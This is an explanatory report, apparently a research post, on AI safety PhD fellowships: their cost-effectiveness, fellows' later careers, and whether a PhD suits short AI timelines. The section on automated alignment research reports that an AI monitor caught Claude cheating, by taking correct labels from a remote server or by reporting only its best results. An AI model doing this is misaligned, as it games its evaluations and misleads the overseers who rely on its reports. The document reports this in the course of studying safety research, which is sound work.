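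Second-year graduate students have been unable to apply for the NSF GRFP since the 2026 round. Applicants already in graduate school must have completed less than one academic year of their first graduate degree, according to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *NSF GRFP updates for 2025-2026*. Many students had followed common advice to wait a year before applying. FABBS, a federation of behavioural and brain science societies, objected in *NSF Makes Late Changes to GRFP Solicitation* (2025) that NSF had changed the rule without enough notice.

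The new rule directs money to people who are still choosing a university or advisor, when an award is most likely to influence their choice. But it excludes anyone who becomes interested in AI safety during the first year and needs money to leave a professor's project in the second. The Future of Life Institute's fellowship used to accept such students but is now paused.

Eligibility has become less certain too. Eos reported in *Graduate Students’ NSF Fellowship Applications Are Being “Returned Without Review”* that NSF rejected at least dozens of applications without review in the 2026 round, even though their topics appeared eligible. The examples were in subjects such as neuroscience and ecology. COSSA's *NSF Skips SBE Funding Opportunity, Limits GRFP Eligibility* (2026) describes new limits for the social sciences in the 2027 round, which could make it harder for students of AI governance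 to apply. Computing remains eligible, and the deadline in NSF's current solicitation is 20 October 2026.

### The cost of an additional PhD

Open Philanthropy budgeted $2.3 million for the ten fellows in its 2020 class, or $230,000 each. Suppose every fellow had an 80% chance of finding other funding for a PhD. On average, two of the ten would then owe their PhDs to the fellowship, and the cost of each additional PhD would be:

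$230,000 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = $1.15 million

The 80% is an assumption, and the cost depends heavily on it. A foreign applicant to a department that had lost its grants might have only a 50% chance of other funding, which would reduce the cost to $460,000. A student already at Stanford with a full assistantship might have a 95% chance, which would raise it to $4.6 million. Fewer NSF fellowships would make a private award to an American student more likely to matter.

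The sum also ignores what happens to the money that the fellowship replaces. If a professor spends the savings on another student, that student is an additional PhD too, though probably not one in safety. The fellowship may also persuade a student who would have had funding anyway to choose safety over another topic. These possibilities can go into one formula:

additional safety PhDs per fellow = (1 − p) + p × t + p × f × s

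Here p is the chance that the fellow would have found other funding. If they would have, t is the chance that the award moved them into safety, f is the chance that the freed money pays for another student, and s is the chance that this other student works on safety. The formula assumes that the fellow works on safety, which is reasonable for Future of Life Institute fellows but optimistic for Open Philanthropy fellows.

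The table keeps the 80% chance of other funding and uses invented values for the rest.

| Assumption | Added per fellow | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| The freed money supports no other student | 0.20 PhDs | $1.15 million |
| It supports another student half the time | 0.60 PhDs | $383,000 |
| It does so half the time, and one in ten of those students works on safety | 0.24 safety PhDs | $958,000 |
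| As in the row above, and the award moves a quarter of the already-funded fellows into safety | 0.44 safety PhDs | $523,000 |

Freed money makes a fellowship look like much better value if every PhD counts, but makes little difference if only safety PhDs count. In that case, persuading already-funded students to change topic matters more. If a student has a 95% chance of other funding and the rest of the last row's assumptions hold, about 71% of the additional safety PhDs would come from changes of topic.

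That is also the number with the least evidence behind it. The NSF study suggests that money alone gives students only a little more freedom over their projects. A fellowship that requires safety research might change more topics, but it also attracts people who would have studied safety anyway. The Future of Life Institute requires that existing students would not otherwise have funding for existential safety research, which targets the right group. Its fellowship would work best for a student with a full assistantship on an unrelated project, a clear safety question and a professor willing to supervise it. Funding a student who already has safety funding from an advisor adds almost nothing to the total, however good their research is.

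## Do recipients stay in AI safety?

Neither Open Philanthropy nor the Future of Life Institute appears to have published figures on what its fellows did after the award. The best public evidence concerns the seven people in Open Philanthropy's first class. Three of them were working on safety-related problems when they won the fellowship in 2018, and they still are, according to the latest descriptions of their work. The other four were doing other research and have not visibly moved into safety since.

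The Future of Life Institute says its fellows have had a "deep and lasting impact" and joined leading institutions, but it gives no numbers.

### What it means to stay

Retention is the share of recipients who work on AI safety, under a stated definition, at a stated time after the award. The time matters because fellows have a strong reason to work on safety while a safety funder is paying them. A count taken two years into a five-year award mostly shows that students kept to the terms, while a count taken two years after the PhD shows more about their own choices.

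The definition of AI safety can change the result even more. A narrow definition includes only people whose stated aim is to reduce the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI. A wide one also includes people who study reliability, robustness, interpretability and social effects such as discrimination. The invented student who wanted to make lending fair would count only under the wide definition.

"Retention" also applies only to recipients who were already in the field. It is reasonable to assume that the Future of Life Institute's fellows were, but Catherine, the Open Philanthropy staff member, said that most of its fellows were not early-career safety researchers. For those fellows, it makes more sense to ask how many entered the field.

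Counting fellows who already worked on safety together with those who didn't can make a funder look better or worse than it is. Suppose 10 of Open Philanthropy's 11 alignment researchers stayed in alignment and 3 of its other 30 fellows moved into it, so that 13 of the 41, or 32%, worked on alignment. If the Future of Life Institute kept 11 of its 17 fellows in safety research, its share would be 65%. The institute would look twice as successful, even though it had lost six safety researchers while Open Philanthropy had lost one and gained three. A useful record would report separately how many fellows stayed in the field and how many entered it.

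### Ten careers

The two funders' technical PhD fellowships have supported 53 people. The table covers ten of them: the whole 2018 class, two fellows from 2019 and Zhijing Jin from 2022. "Related" means the work counts only under the wide definition. Years in brackets show when a source reported the person's post, where known.

| Fellow | Class | Interest when chosen | Latest post on record | Type of work |
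|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aditi Raghunathan | 2018 | Provably reliable and fair machine learning | Assistant professor, Carnegie Mellon (2026) | Related |
| Ruth Fong | 2018 | Understanding neural networks | Lecturer, Princeton | Related |
| Felix Berkenkamp | 2018 | Robots that learn safely | Research scientist, Bosch (2024) | Related |
| Noam Brown | 2018 | Strategic reasoning in games | OpenAI (2026) | Other |
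| Michael Janner | 2018 | Flexible problem-solving | OpenAI (2025) | Other |
| Chris Maddison | 2018 | Inference and optimization | Assistant professor, Toronto (on leave) | Other |
| Jon Gauthier | 2018 | How people learn language | Postdoctoral researcher, UC San Francisco | Other |
| Andrew Ilyas | 2019 | Robust and reliable learning | Fellow at Stanford (2024), then professor at Carnegie Mellon | Related |
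| Julius Adebayo | 2019 | Fairness, privacy and robustness | Chief executive, Guide Labs (2026) | Related |
| Zhijing Jin | 2022 | Language models aligned with human values | Assistant professor, Toronto (2026) | Catastrophic risk, arguably |

Of the ten people in the table, one counts as doing safety work under the narrow definition and six do under the wide one. A retention rate can't be calculated from these ten because the table leaves out the other 43 of the 53 people. Depending on what those 43 do now, the total doing safety work could be from 1 to 44 under the narrow definition and from 6 to 49 under the wide one.

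The ten are also an unrepresentative sample. Open Philanthropy funded all of them and the Future of Life Institute funded only Jin, so the table can't show which funder's fellows stay longer. The table also includes only one of the seven alignment researchers in the 2022 class. It omits Adam Gleave, for example, who had co-founded a safety research group by the end of that year. A full count would almost certainly find more people working to reduce catastrophic risk.

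The 2018 class is complete, however, and nobody in it switched between safety-related work and other work. If three of the seven had ended up in safety-related work at random, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that they were the same three who started in it. At least in this class, the topic a student chose early in the PhD seems to predict their career well.

None of the four fellows who began in other research appears to have moved into safety, even though their class has had eight years to do so, longer than any other. This is some evidence against the idea that a broad fellowship draws talented people into the field. Four people are far too few to reject the idea, though, and a short biography may leave out a side project.

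### The fellows who stayed close to safety

Aditi Raghunathan works on making models both safer and more capable, so a single label can hide much of what she does. When Open Philanthropy chose her, she was a second-year student at Stanford who wanted guarantees that machine learning systems would hold up against adversaries. According to Princeton University, where she was due to give a talk, she now studies how the most advanced models fail and uses the findings to make them more robust and safe. Most of the talk's summary, though, is about helping models to be more original. She proposes training them to predict several tokens together and adding randomness to their output in new ways. The summary ends with reliability, which it describes as a challenge that grows when models act for long periods and take part in high-stakes decisions.

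Her career has gone very well by academic standards. Carnegie Mellon University's *Five CMU Faculty Members Named 2026 Sloan Research Fellows* lists her among the 126 winners of that year's fellowship, a leading award for young scientists.

Ruth Fong took a teaching post at Princeton in 2021. She develops ways to understand models after training and designs models that are interpretable from the start, according to Princeton University's *Ruth Fong*. She also teaches introductory courses, so she probably has less time for research than a colleague in a research post, although a count of people weights them equally.

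Felix Berkenkamp went into industry. In 2024, Bosch's *Our People* described him as a research scientist interested in safe reinforcement learning, which he was already studying with robots in 2018. The Future of Life Institute would probably classify this work as preventing smaller accidents, so he counts as staying in AI safety only under the wide definition.

Julius Adebayo is harder to classify. In 2019 he was an MIT student who had already studied bias and interpretability. He now runs Guide Labs, a company that builds models people can inspect and steer. In *Interpretable Intelligence*, Adebayo (2024) argues that attempts to reverse engineer finished models have produced plausible-looking explanations but no systems that people can reliably steer. He proposes designing models for inspection from the beginning. This is a serious position in interpretability research, and his company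 also uses it to market its work. He opens the piece by discussing the approach of superintelligence, so a generous reader could count him under the narrow definition.

Andrew Ilyas has moved between universities but continued to work on the same subject. Stanford University's *A new Stein Fellow for 2024* describes his research on how training data and the setting in which people use a model affect its performance. He aimed to find general principles for building predictable, reliable systems, which is close to the goal he described to Open Philanthropy as a first-year student.

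Zhijing Jin is the only one of the ten in the narrow category, and she could arguably be placed in the related category instead. In 2022 she told Open Philanthropy that she wanted to use causal inference, the study of cause and effect in data, to make language models more robust and explainable. Some of her laboratory's 11 papers on the Future of Life Institute's list are about how fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards or whether groups of AI agents can cooperate. At least three others are about political bias, human rights or content moderation, and would fit better under social effects.

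### The fellows who did other work

Noam Brown's career is the clearest test of whether an exceptional researcher will turn to safety after a broad award. He was already famous for his poker program when Open Philanthropy chose him. He later worked at Meta, where he helped create CICERO, which plays the negotiation game Diplomacy, and then joined OpenAI. The Stanford NLP Group (2025) lists his specialities as multi-step reasoning, self-play and multi-agent systems.

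Brown's current work grew directly out of his 2018 research. In *RL for LLMs*, a lecture at Stanford, Brown (2026) described a 2015 poker match in which his team's program played 80,000 hands against four professionals for $120,000 in prize money. The program lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes). Research groups had mostly competed by building larger poker programs. Brown described reasoning models as a new way to scale AI, because they use more computing to produce each answer as well as in training.

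This is research on making AI more capable. Brown may well influence safety decisions inside OpenAI in ways a lecture doesn't show, but his public work gives no sign that the fellowship changed his direction.

Michael Janner is a better test of whether an award can redirect someone's research early. He was the only member of the 2018 class who had not yet started a PhD, so he had the most freedom to choose an advisor and a topic. He went to Berkeley and worked with Sergey Levine, a leading researcher on robot learning. On a 2025 copy of his website, Janner described his work at OpenAI as large-scale language modelling, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT.

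The other two are at universities. Maddison studies how patterns in data shape the abilities AI systems acquire in training, and wants to build AI for medicine and biology. Gauthier models how people understand and produce language, and uses the models to explain brain activity. Neither was working on safety when he won the award, so neither is a loss to the field.

Maddison, a fellow in the first class, may also have helped the field by training another fellow. Open Philanthropy's third class, chosen in 2020, two years after his own award, included Dami Choi, a Toronto student he was supervising with David Duvenaud. She wanted to make neural networks faster to train, more reliable and easier to interpret. Retention figures don't count this kind of influence, and four of the ten fellows are now professors who can supervise students of their own.

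The award can also remain a useful credential for someone who works outside AI safety. The University of Toronto still mentions the Open Philanthropy fellowship in Maddison's biography, alongside his part in AlphaGo.

### Does a safety job at an AI company count?

Brown and Janner don't describe their work at OpenAI as safety research, so most counts of recipients who stayed in AI safety would exclude them. Fellows who join a company's safety team are harder to classify.

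One view is that retention should depend on the work people do, regardless of their employer. A researcher who tests models for deception at Anthropic is doing the same kind of work as one who does it at Berkeley. If a count excludes researchers at companies, the retention rate will fall whenever companies hire more safety researchers, even if nobody changes subject. Excluding them would also build a political judgement about employers into what looks like a simple statistic.

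The Future of Life Institute takes the opposite view, and its pledge discourages such moves. A funder that considers them harmful has no reason to count them as successes.

Outsiders often can't tell what a company researcher works on, because job titles can be vague, companies keep much of their research private, and employees can change teams without announcing it. The company may also reassign them. When OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team in 2024, members could stay at the company without necessarily continuing the same work.

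A made-up group of 20 former fellows shows how much the choice matters:

- 8 do safety research at universities or charities
- 6 are on safety teams at AI companies
- 2 build products at those companies
- 4 have left AI

The share of recipients who stayed in AI safety is 70% (14 of 20) if safety teams are counted and 40% (8 of 20) if they are not. If the institute is right that company jobs do harm, and each does as much harm as a university safety job does good, the eight company jobs would cancel out the eight others.

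The best solution is to record each recipient's employer and type of work separately. Readers who disagree about whether jobs at companies count as AI safety could then work out their own totals. With a single percentage, they have to accept the judgement of whoever did the counting.

### Alumni of shorter fellowships

Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, the largest public count of safety fellows, analysed 647 profiles of current and former participants in nine programmes that last months. The largest groups came from MATS (218 people) and GovAI (118). The Long-Term Future Fund's managers used MATS as a comparison for student grants, and GovAI trains researchers in AI governance. About 80% of the alumni appeared to be working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits.

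Clay called that figure directional and warned against treating it as a conclusion. He used AI tools to extract the data quickly, then judged by eye who was working in safety. He told a reader who asked that he had no formal definition of safety work. Several readers were surprised that the share was so high.

The dataset also covers only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who has left the field has less reason to list a three-month safety programme, so the missing alumni are probably less likely to work in safety. If the profiles covered half of all alumni and only 40% of the other half worked in safety, the true share would be 60%.

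A further problem is that some people take one fellowship after another. Clay found that 11.1% of the group did another fellowship after the one he was studying. The figure was 20.2% for ERA, a Cambridge-based research programme, and 6.9% for MATS. Someone on a second temporary award is still in the field but hasn't yet found a lasting job. A commenter saw nothing wrong with this, because some people may need six months of money and mentoring to change careers while others need three.

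Another reader asked how many alumni worked for the companies building the most advanced models. Clay estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, excluding those on safety teams. If none of those 30 is among the 80%, they make up more than a fifth of the alumni not working in safety. The estimate doesn't show how many alumni were on the companies' safety teams, so the 80% can't be recalculated to match the institute's view.

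The dataset is a poor comparison for PhD fellowships even if the 80% figure is right. Open Philanthropy's first class won its awards eight years ago, while many people in the dataset finished their programmes much more recently. If 80% of a group were still in safety after two years and people kept leaving at the same rate, only 41% would remain after eight. The short programmes also choose people who already want to work in safety, so they resemble the Future of Life Institute's fellowship more than Open Philanthropy's. PIBBS, a programme aimed at PhD-level researchers, may be the closest match, but the dataset includes only 31 people from it.

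Surveys aren't necessarily more reliable. MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 replies. An unsigned analysis includes a table covering 106 of the respondents, which implies that about 95% of them worked at an AI safety organisation, but the summary below the table gives the share as 50–80% or more. The table also implies that about 81% worked at a leading AI company, so either many people were counted in both columns or the replies were coded incorrectly.

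According to the analysis, satisfied and successful alumni were more likely to reply, so its results are an upper limit on the programme's effect. Its most useful finding may be how alumni thought MATS had helped them. Thirty-two named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a mentor's reference. If a better CV and new contacts are a large part of the benefit, a PhD fellowship might help people stay in the field through its prestige and events as well as its money.

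### Why high retention isn't proof

Even a perfect count of the recipients who stayed in safety would not show that a fellowship kept them there, because funders choose people they expect to stay. A student who has spent two years on alignment and plans to continue would probably still be in the field with an ordinary assistantship. High retention may therefore mean that the funder predicts careers well, which is valuable only if the fellowship's money or community then makes a difference.

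Selection can also hide a benefit. A funder that deliberately supported students about to leave AI safety for better-paid work would have a lower retention rate than one that chose only the most committed students, but it might have prevented more departures.

The field has also grown. In summer 2026, MATS alone placed about 120 people with about 100 mentors, more than half the number of MATS participants in Clay's dataset. Someone who finished a PhD in robustness in 2026 can find safety jobs that hardly existed in 2018, and would have had the same opportunities without a fellowship. More research is now called AI safety, too, so a researcher can come to be counted as an AI safety researcher without changing what they work on.

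A commenter on Clay's analysis pointed out that a programme's effect could go in either direction. Some participants might otherwise have worked on making AI more capable, while others might have ended up at an AI company only because the programme introduced them to people there. A count of where participants work now doesn't show where they would have gone without the programme.

### What a record of runners-up would show

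The effect of a fellowship on retention is the difference between two groups:

effect = share of fellows in safety − share of similar runners-up in safety

Both groups would have faced the same job growth and changes in vocabulary, so their effects would mostly cancel out. The funders already have what they need to start. Open Philanthropy received more than 1,130 applications in its first four rounds and presumably knows which applicants came closest to winning.

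The record should begin with what each applicant was doing before the decision, including their topic, their other funding and whether they already had an advisor. It should then note their employer and type of work at fixed times, perhaps two, five and eight years later. It should also list other awards, since a student whom one funder rejected may have won money from another. Someone who doesn't know who won should classify the work, because a person who knows might recognize safety research more readily in a fellow's career than in a runner-up's.

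Searching public records for everyone would be better than a survey, since people who left the field are less likely to respond. Privacy is a reasonable concern, particularly for rejected applicants. Clay shares his data only with people he approves, because it contains personal information. The funders could publish totals without names.

The main difficulty is again the small number of fellows, and adding more runners-up would help only a little. With 200 runners-up instead of 53, random variation could still easily produce a gap of about 15 percentage points, down from about 19. A study would need around 390 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of 10 points.

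MATS is in a better position to do this, because it is larger and gives many applicants a numerical score. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. On the track for experimental research, language models graded the applications, and MATS combined the grades as follows:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Roughly the top 600 applicants went on to the final stage. The applicants ranked 590th and 610th must have been very similar, but only the 590th could still win a place. Researchers could compare the later careers of people just above and just below that cutoff. But the difference would be small, because at most about one in five finalists received an offer. If a place raised someone's chance of working in safety by 30 percentage points, the gap at the cutoff would be at most about 6 points. Comparing the last people whom mentors accepted with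 the first people on their waiting lists would be more informative.

PhD funders could get cleaner evidence on whether fellowships keep people in AI safety by using a partial lottery. A funder with ten awards might give five to its clear favourites and draw lots for the other five among 15 finalists it considers equally good. The ten who lose the draw would be a fair comparison group for the five who win. One round would be far too small to be conclusive, but several funders could use the same method for several years and combine their results. If the first students started in autumn 2028, there would be little evidence about their careers before the mid-2030s, because they would need to finish their PhDs first.

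## Does a five-year PhD make sense if advanced AI may come sooner?

A student who applies to PhD programmes in December 2026 will start in autumn 2027 and finish in about 2032. Forecasts published in 2026 for the arrival of advanced AI range from 2027 to 2050, so AI could overtake human researchers during the student's first term, or not until 18 years after they graduate.

Some of the research students publish during a PhD is useful straight away, but the skills and standing they gain are mostly useful after they graduate. If advanced AI arrives early, it therefore reduces the value of those skills and that standing much more than the value of the research.

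### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that revises its forecasts every few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved member Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

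The forecasts changed much more on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. At that point, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

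Their main reason was a review of Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, which Anthropic's staff used mainly as a research assistant. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates because Anthropic's redactions limited what METR could publish, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports.

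Lifland and colleagues wrote their update quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of an acceleration this large by November was under 4%. The new evidence may justify the change, but a change this big also shows how unstable these dates are, and a five-year PhD would span about 20 quarterly updates.

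Other forecasters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to arrive later. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) reports that Metaculus, a public forecasting site, gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033. In July 2026, the site's question on the first general AI system had a median forecast of October 2032. That question requires one system to pass a long, adversarial Turing test and assemble a model car, among other tasks, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date.

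The latest date is 2050, the experts' median in a survey of AI experts and successful forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, according to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work and costs no more than five times as much as a person. The median assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel did not consider certain.

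Recent experience slightly favours the earlier forecasts. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with the last 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. However, someone who predicts the next 18 months well may still be wrong about when AI will replace whole professions.

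### How much of a PhD comes before advanced AI?

A simple model shows how much these dates matter. Suppose advanced AI arrives at a constant yearly rate h, so that the chance it has not arrived after t years is e^(−ht). A rate of 0.1 means roughly a 10% chance in any one year, and a rate of 0.3 means about 26%. For a five-year PhD, averaging that chance over the degree gives the expected share of the student's time that comes before arrival:

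expected share of PhD time = (1 − e^(−5h)) / (5h)

The chance of finishing the whole degree first is:

chance of finishing = e^(−5h)

The table also includes a student who produces nothing useful at the start and then improves steadily, which is closer to how people learn research. The matches with forecasts are approximate, and the forecasts concern different kinds of AI.

| Rate h | Forecast with a similar date | PhD time before arrival | Research output before arrival, if it rises steadily | Chance of finishing first |
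|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Forecasting Research Institute: AGI, median 2050 | 93% | 91% | 86% |
| 0.1 | Metaculus: AGI, median 2033 | 79% | 72% | 61% |
| 0.3 | Kokotajlo in August: superhuman AI researcher, 50% before 2029 | 52% | 39% | 22% |
| 0.6 | Lifland and colleagues in November: all white-collar work, 35–65% before 2028 | 32% | 18% | 5% |

At a rate of 0.3 per year, a student would on average get through about half of a five-year PhD before advanced AI arrives, but would have only about a one-in-five chance of finishing the degree by then. A project that produces something useful in the second year is therefore much safer than one that does so only in the fifth.

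These figures start in autumn 2027 and assume that advanced AI has not arrived by then. Someone applying in December 2026 would start about nine months later. Counting from December 2026, the chance of finishing the PhD before advanced AI arrives is 56% at an annual rate of 0.1 and 18% at 0.3. At 0.6, there is a 36% chance that advanced AI arrives before the first class.

A student who doesn't know which forecast to believe can average the chances of finishing the PhD before advanced AI arrives. Annual rates of 0.03 and 0.6 give chances of 86% and 5%, which average to 46% if the student weights them equally. Averaging the rates first, to 0.315, would wrongly give 21%. A long plan can remain reasonable for a student who takes short timelines seriously but also gives substantial weight to long ones.

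The model leaves out several things that could change the answer. It assumes a constant rate, which doesn't fit forecasts that put most of the risk in one or two years. If 2027 passes without superhuman AI researchers, people would have reason to lower their estimates for 2028. A pause in development could give students more time, and might increase the demand for people who can check whether it is safe to continue.

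In the model, human research also stops being useful when advanced AI arrives. It might stay useful for longer, because people may still need to check AI systems' work or decide how to use the systems. It could also stop being useful sooner, because companies could make the most important safety decisions months before their systems can do every researcher's job.

### The case against starting

The most common objection is that a PhD takes too long. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, by someone who quit a technical AI safety PhD in Germany, gives reasons not to start one. The writer accepts that a PhD can be right for some people and is less sure that the arguments apply in other countries. Time matters even if advanced AI comes late, because early work in a growing field can help everyone who joins later. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so ten people working for ten years can achieve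 more than 100 people working for one.

However, PhD students can contribute before they graduate. Dan Hendrycks, an Open Philanthropy fellow, released MMLU around the end of his second year, and Collin Burns, another fellow, published his work on detecting models' hidden knowledge during his second year. Both were exceptional students with earlier research experience. A beginner who spends two years on courses and unsuccessful projects would have produced much less by 2029.

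Another objection is that university researchers have too little access to the most advanced models. Advanced AI is more likely to come soon if companies can build it by extending current methods, and those companies have the models and computing power. So a student who expects advanced AI soon has reason to work at a company both because time is short and because the relevant systems are there.

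Some safety research needs only modest resources. Erik Jenner's chess study and Adam Gleave's Go attacks needed no access to a company's unreleased models. But neither could show how an unreleased language model behaves inside the company that built it. Students who need access to such a model should arrange a partnership or a visit before they commit to the topic.

A PhD also means giving up other work. Someone who could join a company's safety team or a government institute in 2027 might influence decisions that will be made before they could finish a thesis. A participant in an online discussion complained that aspiring researchers often choose a PhD because they expect to have no influence if AI comes soon. The participant thought these researchers underestimate what they could do in the next few years, particularly in governance and other work outside research.

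Short AI timelines are a strong argument against a PhD for someone who already has a good job offer, but a weaker one for someone whose real alternative is months of applications or unsupervised work. Some researchers would also be poor at urgent jobs such as policy advising, however short the timelines are.

### The case for a PhD

Adam Gleave, who completed a PhD with support from Open Philanthropy and co-founded a safety research group, makes the strongest argument for the PhD as research training. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, he calls research leads, who must develop good research ideas and recognize bad ones, one of the field's main shortages. He considers a PhD a much better way to learn these skills than independent research or an engineering-focused job.

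His argument depends on how much better the PhD makes someone's later work. Let a be the value of a year of PhD research and k the value of a year of work after the degree, each compared with the same year in the job the student could take now. If we ignore retirement, the PhD produces more value before advanced AI arrives when:

a(1 − e^(−5h)) + k × e^(−5h) > 1

If a year of PhD research is worth half as much as a year in the job, the degree would have to make later work at least 1.3 times as valuable to be worthwhile at a rate of 0.1, 2.7 times at 0.3 and 10.5 times at 0.6. One participant in an online discussion used a threefold improvement as an example, which would justify the PhD at rates up to about 0.32. But nobody has measured the real improvement, and people also learn in jobs.

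The growth of the field makes the test harder to pass. Another participant estimated that doing a year of work on building the safety community one year earlier made it 10–20% more valuable. If the same applies to research, then at a rate of 0.1, later work would have to be 1.8 to 2.6 times as valuable, instead of 1.3 times.

Students can also leave early. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* points out that a PhD doesn't commit anyone to six years, so a student can take a more influential job when one appears. This flexibility is useful if forecasts change suddenly. But leaving may upset the advisor and make them less willing to take another student interested in safety.

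The freedom to leave a PhD is less useful to some foreign students. A student visa normally depends on staying enrolled, so someone who leaves for a job may need new permission to work, and the employer may not be able to wait for it. A PhD place can still let foreign students live in a country such as the United States without an employer to sponsor a work visa.

University researchers can criticise AI companies more freely than the companies' employees can. METR's review shows why outside scrutiny is useful. According to KSL, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". But METR is a non-profit, not a university, so independent scrutiny doesn't require a PhD. METR also needed Anthropic's permission to see the data, and few students could get that permission.

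Longer mentoring is another advantage of a PhD. A good advisor can spend years improving a student's judgement about which questions are worth asking, while a short programme may provide a mentor for only three months. Still, some advisors have little time or know little about safety. A student who expects advanced AI soon may learn more from a strong mentor at a short programme than from a famous professor they rarely see.

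Finally, a PhD is valuable if advanced AI comes late. A student who finishes in 2032 could train others and lead research for decades. A researcher who prepares only for advanced AI arriving in 2027 could be poorly placed in 2035. A forecast of advanced AI "within ten years" covers any time in that period. People sometimes hear it as "in about ten years", which makes a five-year degree seem safer than it is.

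### How much alignment research can AI already do?

If AI can do most safety research by 2029, a student who starts in 2027 may spend years learning skills that are no longer scarce. In 2026, Anthropic reported three experiments on this with AI agents that can plan and run research tasks by themselves.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), published in March, presented an agent that fixes safety failures in language models with very little human help. It reduced sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and the success of some attempts to trick models into breaking their rules. Jifan Zhang did the work through Anthropic's fellowship, so a programme much shorter than a PhD helped automate a kind of research that PhD students do. In April, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described an experiment in which Claude, the company's AI model, looked for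 ways to use weak models to teach stronger ones.

In the broader August study, Anthropic gave Claude ten kinds of alignment failure to work on, including deception, sycophancy and violations of privacy. For each one, Claude searched the literature, proposed a method and training data, trained a small model and tested the result. It then used what it had learned to try again. A second AI agent checked each proposed method against the rules before Claude tried it. Claude was not allowed to train the small model to copy Claude's behaviour, and the researchers rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

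They measured success as the share of the safety gap that a method closed:

gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

For example, a model that improved from 60 to 94 out of 100 would have closed 85% of its gap. Across the ten failures, Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. Its best methods also worked on tests it had not seen during the research and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

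Anthropic also gave 28 human safety researchers up to eight hours to propose methods. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap on average, compared with 20% for the six people who worked on that problem. These averages exaggerate Claude's lead. Its best method for deception was only 20% better than the best human proposal, and the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Anthropic says the result is weak evidence about who is better, and sees it more as support for letting Claude find promising methods that people then refine.

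In another test, closer to real product development, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, that hadn't yet gone through most of its usual alignment training. In 60 hours, using just over 2,000 training examples, Sonnet closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus. This could save a company a great deal of work, but the comparison covers only the failures that the tests measured.

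Claude relied mostly on published ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of its proposals involved training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a known technique. An AI monitor also found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%) and may have missed others. Anthropic had recently learned that Claude could cheat by taking the correct labels from a remote server or reporting only its best results. The study didn't test whether the fixes lasted through extensive further training, and it couldn't test failures that have no benchmark.

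These limits suggest that the PhD topics most at risk are those that mainly involve trying known methods until a benchmark score rises. AI may do that work in a weekend. Finding a failure nobody has measured, or showing that a popular test gives misleading results, is harder to automate. Researchers did this kind of work when they challenged the results of Collin Burns's probe.

AI tools can also help students do more. Anthropic has released the software from the August study, so a student with enough computing power could use it to run tests that would once have taken months. METR found that people still directed Anthropic's research, but it also saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic expects in its full report that leading companies may eventually let such agents automate alignment research. Students starting in 2027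 can therefore probably expect their everyday work to change several times before they graduate.

Anthropic ran the experiments, built the model and sells it, so independent researchers should check the results. But the experiments already weaken the claim that alignment research is too difficult for AI to contribute much.

### Do safety employers want PhDs?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the safety jobs in 2025 or 2026 that required a doctorate, but the available evidence suggests that a PhD is useful for some jobs and unnecessary for many others.

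The need for a PhD is clearest at universities, which generally require professors to have one. Gleave's view of research leads is also relevant because his organisation employs researchers, though he didn't show that employers reject good candidates without PhDs. He did a PhD and succeeded, so he may see its benefits more easily than someone who left after three years.

Short programmes offer another way into research jobs. Anthropic has hired fellows from its own programme after a short period of supervised work. Some of them may already have had doctorates, so this doesn't prove that Anthropic cares little about the degree. Anyone who might be ready for a research job should apply for a few before committing to a PhD.

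If EA Funds is right that the field has too few organisations to employ the people it trains, more PhDs won't automatically lead to more safety research. Some graduates could start new organisations or university groups, but others would compete for the same jobs.

AI may change what employers look for. Anthropic's August study suggests they will need fewer people to run routine experiments and more who can choose questions and judge results. Gleave associates those skills with a PhD. But employers might also hire fewer researchers overall, or prefer experience with the latest models to a long publication record.

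### What could a funder buy instead?

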